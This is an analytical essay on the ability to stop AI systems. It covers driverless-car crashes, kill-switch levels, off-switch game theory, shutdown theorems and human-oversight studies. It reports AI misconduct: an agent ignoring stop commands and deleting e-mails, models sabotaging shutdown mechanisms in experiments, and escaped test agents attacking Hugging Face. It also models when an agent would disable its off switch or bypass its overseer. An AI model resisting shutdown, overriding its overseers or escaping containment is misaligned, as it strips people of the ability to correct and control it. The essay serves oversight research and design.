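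Human intervention came too late to help. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car stopped after 8.8 seconds because the pedestrian's body had made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault. If it had not registered the fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car at the kerb was safer for the traffic behind than one stopped in a lane, but any movement was dangerous for the woman underneath. The software could choose correctly only if it had detected where she was. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should briefly wait for a remote operator, even if it blocks the road.

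His advice seems right for collisions, but staying still is not always safer. Stranded Cruise cars had previously blocked traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged the company to make its cars move out of the way. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said its update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

Cruise also had to decide whether to stop the rest of its fleet. Koopman criticises the company for letting the other cars keep driving after such a severe injury. Cruise paused its driverless fleet only on 26 October, two days after California had suspended its permits. On the morning after the accident, nobody could have known how likely a similar collision was, which supports Koopman's case for an early pause. Cruise needed about three weeks of analysis to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious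 injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected harm from those weeks of driving may have been small.

#### A safe state for the benefits office

Switching off an automated benefits system could leave people without money for food or rent. A safe state would keep existing payments going, hold unsent letters, and tell claimants that their cases were on hold. It would also need staff to handle urgent claims. Ten officials spending ten minutes on each claim could decide 480 a day by hand. That is under a quarter of the usual number, but it might cover claims from people with no other income.

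If the fault produced only wrong refusals, the office could hold all refusals and let grants go out as usual. This throttling would avoid most of the delay to people who are owed money. The official can choose it only if she knows what sort of errors the system is making and the software company has made it possible to hold one kind of decision separately.

### Where to stop a system that runs in many places

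Much modern AI runs on rented computers in distant data centres and acts through other companies' services. Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. A model can produce a request to send an e-mail, but a program with access to the account has to carry it out. Cancelling that program's password or cutting its connection stops the e-mail, whatever the model produces.

Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her e-mail and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent tried to delete her e-mails despite her repeated commands to stop. Yue said it had lost her original instruction when it condensed the record of their conversation to save space. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reports that she could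 not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Some models have also worked against a shutdown in experiments. Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Perez cites, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and in a separate set of realistic scenarios models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, making this one of the rarer kinds of misbehaviour. Even so, a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

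People can intervene at several places outside the model. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes levels from software and communications down to chips and buildings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in November 2026. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch, which need not be the AI system's developer. At each level the owner can act narrowly or broadly. The table applies this idea to five places where people can stop a system.

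| Where the stop acts | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Block one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | Copies of the model elsewhere; tasks already handed to other software |
| Tools and credentials | Cancel one password or digital key | Cancel all of an agent's access | Instructions already sent; accounts that nobody knew about |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Work on the machine itself |
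| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole group of chips | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | Shut down one section | Cut power to the whole site | Copies at other sites |

A narrow stop requires the owner to know whom or what to block. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody. A method of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter against that method, then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July.

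Cancelling credentials is usually more precise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs to pursue its goals. Its vendor says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product controls. If an agent has obtained a password elsewhere, someone has to discover that password before it can be cancelled.

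Hardware stops are harder for software to avoid but further from everyday use. *Axios* cites a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all such chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists controls for data centres, including switches that disable chips and limits on the connections between chips. The Indian Express (2026) reports that redesigning chips in this way could take years.

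Cutting the power to a single data centre may not stop the system, because operators equip these sites with backup systems that preserve customers' work during an outage, and large AI services run in several places at once. A broader shutdown interrupts more unrelated services. *The Indian Express* adds that hackers might take over a kill switch. Attackers have already targeted safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely.

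Tasks that an AI system has scheduled and instructions it has sent also remain after it is stopped. If the benefits official switches off the decision software, a separate program may still print the letters in its queue. A bank may still carry out that morning's payment instructions, and another department may start recovering a supposed debt. The software company might also run a backup server that takes over when the main one stops responding, which would defeat the stop unless the official's command reached both servers. A complete stop procedure therefore needs a list of everything that acts on the system's decisions.

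When an agent escapes its test environment, even its developer may not know what to stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The target of such an attack can protect its own machines but cannot shut down the agents.

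Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an escaped agent may require several broad switches and more coordination among their owners. Somebody has to find out where the incident started, choose the least disruptive combination of measures, reach the people who control them and check that the measures worked. In the delay formula, each task adds time before the halt is complete. By contrast, if a customer misuses a commercial model through a known account, the provider may only need to block that account.

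### Harms that a stop handles well and badly

People seldom stop an AI system while it is causing harm. Perez had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and settled their disagreements himself. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were technical stops in real time. The rest came from companies, public authorities, courts and infrastructure providers. The database poorly measures how well stop buttons work, because a stop that prevents an accident is unlikely to appear in it.

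The obstacles also varied with the type of harm. Among the cases where a stop was possible but missing, 92% of those involving economic harm lacked someone with the authority to order one, while 80% of those involving physical harm lacked the technology. The classification depended partly on judgment, but the difference is large. A benefits office will therefore probably find it harder to decide who may stop its system than to build a way to stop it.

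A stop is well suited to:

- a fault that harms many people a little at a time and comes to light early, such as a wrong income limit in the benefits software;
- harmful output that ends with the service, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts;
- misuse through one known account, which the provider can block while other customers carry on;
- a dangerous product that can wait safely while engineers repair it, such as an aircraft on the ground.

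It is poorly suited to:

- harm that happens faster than a person can react, unless the stop is automatic;
- a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a file;
- the benefits system's 40 ordinary errors a day, which an official could prevent only by leaving the system off;
- an assistant that drifts beyond its task in small steps, none of which seems to justify a stop;
- damage that continues after the halt, as in Perez's imagined case of an agent that diverts power from desalination plants, which would take days to recover;
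- an agent with copies or stolen passwords that nobody has found.

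## What the power to stop is worth when the overseer knows little

The value of a stop button also depends on how well the overseer can tell harmful actions from useful ones. AI researchers can quantify this with a simple model called the off-switch game, though they built it to study whether a machine that could disable its own off switch would have any reason not to.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that is considering one action on a person's behalf, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to her, where a positive number means that it helps and a negative number that it does harm. She knows U but cannot fully spell out her preferences, so the machine has only probabilities to go on. Its goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for her. It moves first and has three choices:

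- act without asking, disabling the off switch if necessary, so that she gets U;
- switch itself off, so that she gets 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the machine off (0).

E[U] is the probability-weighted average of U, the value of acting. A machine that doesn't wait can get at most max(E[U], 0) on average, the larger of the average value of acting and the zero it gets by shutting down. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, that person allows useful actions and stops harmful ones, which gives a value of 0 whenever the action would have been harmful. The average value of waiting is then E[max(U, 0)].

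Waiting for such a person is never worse than not waiting. max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. If the machine assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm, waiting is strictly better, even when the probability of harm is very small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a general theorem of decision theory that free information cannot make a decision worse on average if the decider uses it properly.

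The argument requires that the person's choice depend on U and that the machine be uncertain about U. If the switch were operated at random, waiting would be worth p × E[U], where p is the chance that the action goes ahead, and this never beats the better of acting and shutting down. A machine that is certain of U gains no information from the person's choice, and if it expects her to make mistakes, it does better by deciding without her. Conventional designs give the machine a fixed objective and no uncertainty about it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend building some in.

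### Putting numbers on the overseer's judgment

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

- Acting unasked is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The perfect judge adds 6, because she prevents a loss of 20 in 30% of cases. Suppose instead that she judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is useful or harmful. Useful actions then contribute 7q, and the harmful ones she fails to stop subtract 6(1 − q). Waiting is worth 7q − 6(1 − q) = 13q − 6, which exceeds the value of acting without waiting, 1, only if q is greater than 7/13, or about 0.54.

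| The person | Value of waiting | Gain over acting unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Always judges rightly | 7 | 6 |
| Is right 90% of the time | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Is right 70% of the time | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Never presses the button | 1 | 0 |
| Always presses the button | 0 | −1 |

An overseer who never presses the stop button adds nothing, since every action goes ahead as it would have without her. An overseer who decides by coin toss does worse, because she blocks half the useful actions.

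Real overseers may be better at recognizing harmful actions than useful ones, or the reverse. In this example, the gain from having an overseer is 6 times the share of harmful actions she stops, minus 7 times the share of useful actions she stops. An overseer who stops half the harmful actions and a tenth of the useful ones adds 3 − 0.7 = 2.3.

The formula also fits the official in the invented benefits office if the "action" is letting the system run for another day. With the same numbers as before, the system works well on 70% of days and has a bad fault on 30%, although serious faults would be much rarer in practice. If she knows only that the system is on, she can't tell faulty days from good ones and will stop the same share of both. Stopping a fifth of all days gains 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and loses 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, so she does best never to press the button. If she had the same button but also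 had a screen of refusal rates, she might stop 60% of the faulty days and only 5% of the good ones, for a net gain of 3.6 − 0.35 = 3.25.

A stop button can still be useful to an overseer who knows little if somebody else supplies the knowledge in time, as in the earlier case of the faulty income data. Perez also makes knowledge part of his legal theory of stopping. He asks what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts, as well as who has the authority and the technical means to stop the system.

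If 40% of days were faulty, running the system would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. An official who could not tell faulty days from good ones should then leave it off altogether. She could reach that conclusion from the overall figures without any monitoring, and the decision is about whether the office should use the system at all.

### When the machine knows things the person does not

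The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and gives the person and the machine different information. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code for the job that suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

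| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always waits, a person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 from letting it run, so she stops it. With version 2.0, the average is +2, so she lets it run. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the machine runs old code at once, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and waits only when it has new code. This strategy averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The machine therefore bypasses the person half the time under the best strategy, even though she is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

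If the machine could show her which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always wait without loss if the person has all the machine's information, or if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. If the machine has all the person's information, it never needs to wait.

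Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases where this happens under the best strategy, and others where a limited channel of communication has the same effect. The average result never gets worse, because the person and the machine can always ignore the extra information. But anyone who also wants the machine to wait cannot assume that every additional report or dashboard will help.

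The best strategy is best only if the machine shares the person's goals. A designer who doubts this might require the machine always to wait, which lowers the average from 7/4 to 1. If the machine passed its information on to the person, the person could stay in charge without this loss of 0.75.

These models also leave out the losses caused by waiting. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the original game hold only if asking causes no loss. If each question in the worked case above lowered the payoff by 3, waiting would be worth 13q − 9, and the person would have to be right about 77% of the time instead of 54%. An office with 2,000 decisions a day could not ignore such losses.

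Later models focus on whether the machine asks the person before acting. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or investigate. She cannot override an action unless the machine has consulted her about it, so her protection depends on whether it asks. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), each side also has private information, the person about what she wants and the machine about how good its proposal is likely to be.

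### Why a machine might not wait for a fallible person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have an off switch. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and the child could not recognise a driving fault, so giving the child an off switch would only make the journey more dangerous.

The model for adults assumes that they err mostly when little is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to that person and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10 in the worked case, the person would allow 73% of the useful actions and 12% of the harmful ones, and waiting would be worth about 4.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have,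 and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

How reliable the person must be depends heavily on how sure the machine already is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with a digital assistant that may book a hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant thinks that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is only slightly better. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth:

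0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, whereas in the worked case asking was still worthwhile with an error rate of up to 46%. The threshold is lower here because the assistant is so confident about the hotel that Alice's answer would rarely correct a mistake, while each wrong "no" would lose her a good booking. Her answer might mislead the assistant because it mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

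Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring, which the original game treats as much the same. With a 2% error rate, deferring to Alice is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth accepts that it seems sensible for a machine to overrule people who are probably wrong if it starts with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and they would now have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences correctly. If a machine were wrongly confident that people would accept a permanently orange sky in exchange for stopping climate change, it might go ahead without asking.

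He also objects that a machine may not value information. The theorem behind the game applies only to a machine that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory demands. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad outcomes, and a machine built on one of them may avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should have some doubt about its own reasoning.

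These objections challenge the guarantee that a machine will wait, but they don't establish how often it would refuse. Neth accepts that refusals might be rare, though he sees no good reason to assume so and notes that a single refusal could be irreversible. The argument from misleading answers seems to matter more in practice, because people often make mistakes. It also supports putting the stop outside the machine's control, where the machine's estimate of the overseer can't affect whether it stops.

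### Learning systems that ignore interruptions

Interrupting a system that is still learning poses a further problem, because the interruptions can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

In one thought experiment, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time the robot needs to go out, the outdoor job now pays 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out. A more capable system might learn to disable the button. If interruptions happened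 to leave a system better placed to earn rewards, it would learn to provoke them.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as though nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, rather than as an event in its surroundings, such as rain. After a stop signal, the robot follows an imposed policy, such as standing still, with probability θ, and otherwise follows its own policy.

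Their formal condition starts from the experience the robot has gathered up to some moment, including all the interruptions. It compares the reward the robot would earn from then on under its own policy, without further interruptions, with the reward the best possible policy would earn from the same position. The system is safely interruptible if the gap between the two shrinks to zero over time. This must hold whatever rule decides when interruptions occur and whatever behaviour they impose, for some schedule in which θ rises towards 1.

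Two standard learning methods differ on this point because of a detail in how they estimate the value of an action. Both add the immediate reward to an estimate of what will follow:

- Q-learning: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the method moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one. When the operator shuts the robot down in the rain, the best next action is still to carry the box, so Q-learning still values the trip outside at about 1. Sarsa uses the shutdown itself, which is worth 0 here, so its estimate falls towards 0.5. Only Q-learning therefore meets the condition. A simple change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the altered version, Safe Sarsa, uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy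 instead of the one the operator imposed.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires some stop signals to fail while the robot is learning. If interruptions always worked from the start, the robot might never find out what lies beyond the point where people stop it, and so could not learn the best policy. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a signal fails with probability 1/√n after n visits to a situation, which is one in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. Designers can choose a smaller failure rate, but it cannot be zero throughout. Such failures may be tolerable in a simulator, but hardly in a robot working near people.

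In the off-switch game, the machine treats a press of the button as evidence that its plan was bad. A safely interruptible machine learns nothing from the press, which is an advantage if the overseer often presses it for poor reasons. But if she stops a robot because it is about to hit someone, the robot will be just as inclined to try it again. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already specified the rewards correctly, so the robot would have to learn not to hit people from a penalty in those rewards.

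"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that safe interruptibility is possible, in a slightly weaker sense, even for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. High intelligence therefore does not by itself make a system resist interruption. The paper leaves unclear whether the result extends easily to methods that adjust a system's policy directly, which now include common ways of training language models.

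### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Agents that plan ahead and prefer some outcomes to others are a harder case. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult. In his sense, an agent "prefers" something if it acts as though it does, whether or not it has feelings about it.

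The first theorem is that an agent will try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the outcome without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Suppose an agent values staying on at 8 and shutting down at 3, and the probability that someone presses the button is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 0.9 if the agent encourages it. The expected value is then 5.5 for leaving the button alone, 7.5 for trying to prevent the press, and 3.5 for encouraging it, so the agent tries to prevent the press.

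The theorem does not require numerical values. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that, of two outcomes, it wants a higher chance of the one it prefers. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, and adding other options must not change these preferences. Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally must make no difference to it. Finally, the agent must not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.

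The second theorem shows that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually care whether somebody presses the button. Thornley imagines an agent that looks for facts and can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is exactly indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent to at most 6, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to influence how long it runs. The theorem assumes completeness: the agent can rank any two options or regards them as exactly equal.

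The third theorem is that patient agents will give up immediate rewards to control the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first. If it expects a shutdown after the first period, it will forgo those 50 facts and work on preventing the shutdown instead. Patience therefore makes agents harder to stop, but agents that will not wait for larger rewards are of little use.

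Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure they had solved this problem by training agents to dislike tampering with the button. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its mistakes, talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to restrain it when it finds an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can similarly change an agent's choice. It is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent between complying and tampering. Thorstad concludes that the theorems support fears of catastrophe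 only if one also assumes that agents will be badly confused about human wishes, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically.

He seems right that the theorems do not show that a well-disposed agent would ignore a warning. But his reply works best when the person asking has good grounds. A request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong if it comes from an official who has watched refusals double overnight, but not if it comes from one who stops the system at random. Neth's hotel case shows that an agent that is confident enough may discount even a fairly reliable person. Thornley's theorems are more useful as a guide for designers, since an agent that is certain not to tamper with its button must break at least one of their conditions. Thorstad considers the experiments in which models resisted shutdown too narrow to show what future models would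 do in a catastrophe.

### Agents that do not mind how long they run

One proposed answer is to make the agent's preferences incomplete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent prefers finding 5 facts by noon to finding 4 by noon, but has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at six. This differs from exact indifference, because finding one more fact in the longer run would not make the agent prefer it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will choose as though the probability of each length did not matter, which removes its motive to prevent or cause a shutdown.

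Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained systems this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their method reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while doing as well as it can within each. They applied it to game-playing agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the trained systems varied their lengths and pursued their goals effectively on tasks they had not met in training.

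Such an agent may, however, pass up worthwhile opportunities to run for longer. Thorstad describes a small grid on which an agent collects coins. The game ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the shutdown by three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, whereas a fully neutral one does so only half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one 50.5 on average. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness misses this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best result for the game length it chose.

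How much this matters depends on the work. Software that decides benefit claims one at a time would lose little by being neutral, since running tomorrow doesn't help it decide today's claim. An agent running a months-long project might have to renew a licence or move to another server to finish. A neutral agent might not do this, so people might have to do it instead. Whether neutrality is worth this drawback depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist a stop, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about how likely that is.

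## Whether overseers notice the fault and stop the system

Even a system that never resists being stopped keeps running until someone stops it. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem well enough to see that stopping the system would help, have the authority to order the stop, be willing to use that authority, and act before the harm is done.

A weakness at any step limits how often an overseer stops a faulty system. If she has a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps, given that she has completed the ones before, she stops the system in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). If she notices only half of all faults, the figure drops to 33%. Giving her unquestioned authority would then raise it to 36%, while monitoring that let her notice 80% of faults would raise it to 52%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured all five steps together for a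 real AI system, but there is evidence on each step.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a person who oversees an AI system actually reduces its risks. They propose four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet:

- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
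- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on that action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

A stop button gives an overseer causal power at most. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options" that only seem to give the overseer influence, as when a stop button is broken or everyone in the workplace ignores what the overseer does. The kind of power an overseer needs also depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that rates university applications may only need to be able to disregard a rating and report the problem to the provider.

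An overseer's self-control depends partly on the job. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even a conscientious overseer will fail the self-control condition.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. On this view, the invented benefits office would be unfair to blame its official for a month of wrong refusals if it had given her a stop button but no information.

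The four conditions come from philosophical argument and a reading of earlier research, and they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. They are most useful for working out why a particular overseer failed.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. An operator who can't match the machine's calculations can't verify them as they happen, and can only judge in a general way whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", a passage the EDPS quotes. She also cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an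 hour when little happens on it.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest against checking decisions one by one. Deciding to stop a system may require only the general judgment that Bainbridge thought people could still make. The benefits official cannot recalculate 2,000 claims a day, but she could see that refusals had doubled. She may also have information that is not in the software, such as the fact that the tax office has sent faulty data. However, she might miss a rise in wrong decisions from 2% to 5%, because the results may still look acceptable. Boredom is a problem whether she is checking individual decisions or watching the overall results.

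A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how these problems can combine. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

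| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The car recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and prepares to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

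The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Video from inside the car showed that she looked down at the centre console, where she had put the phone, for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. The operator had completed the three-week training course, driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award a few months earlier. Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. The company had moved to a single operator per car and did not supervise its operators properly, although it had cameras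 that could have revealed her inattention.

The car also gave the operator very little help. Uber had programmed the one-second pause so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take over if the danger was real. But the alert came only after the pause, when the car was about 12 feet from the woman. Nobody could have reacted in time, so the design depended on the operator seeing the danger herself. We cannot infer from one crash how often operators lose attention, but in this case Uber made the operator the last safeguard without keeping her alert or warning her in time.

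### Understanding what the system has got wrong

An overseer who is paying attention may still trust a wrong output. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists, including experienced ones, were significantly less accurate.

Explanations do not always help people notice a system's errors. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians who were choosing antidepressants, also described by the EDPS, incorrect recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. These clinicians could look at each case, while someone watching thousands of automated decisions has less information about each one.

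People can also reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested for both mistakes in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game with money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

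The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided alone;
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality;
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers had told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow its advice as the second group were to follow the fair system's. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led to discrimination against women and Italians.

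Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias, because the professionals often ignored both systems. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic system therefore influenced people who did not trust it much, and their frequent overrides did not remove its bias.

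The experiment concerned choices between two applicants for small payments, and nobody could switch the system off, so it is better evidence about overrides than about stops. The professionals knew about the fault and their decisions still reflected it, which counts against relying on a warning alone. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

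### Having the authority and being willing to use it

Polish advisers could formally override the profiling of job seekers, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they changed just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

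The algorithm put about 30% of job seekers in the category for people with the most serious difficulties, and in practice the job centres offered them little help.

A low override rate would be good news if the algorithm were almost always right, but the job centres did not think it was. In a government evaluation, 80% of them wanted the system changed and 44% considered profiling useless in their daily work. These opinions do not show how many results the advisers should have changed, but they make it unlikely that the advisers agreed with all of the 99% they accepted.

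In the end, other institutions stopped the system. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have decided by itself which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) used the Polish case to study what shapes oversight by frontline staff. Earlier research had focused on the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines. She identifies policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology as other influences. If she is right, training on automation bias would not have helped an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

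Some people who are supposed to provide oversight have no authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that, according to the EDPS, had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

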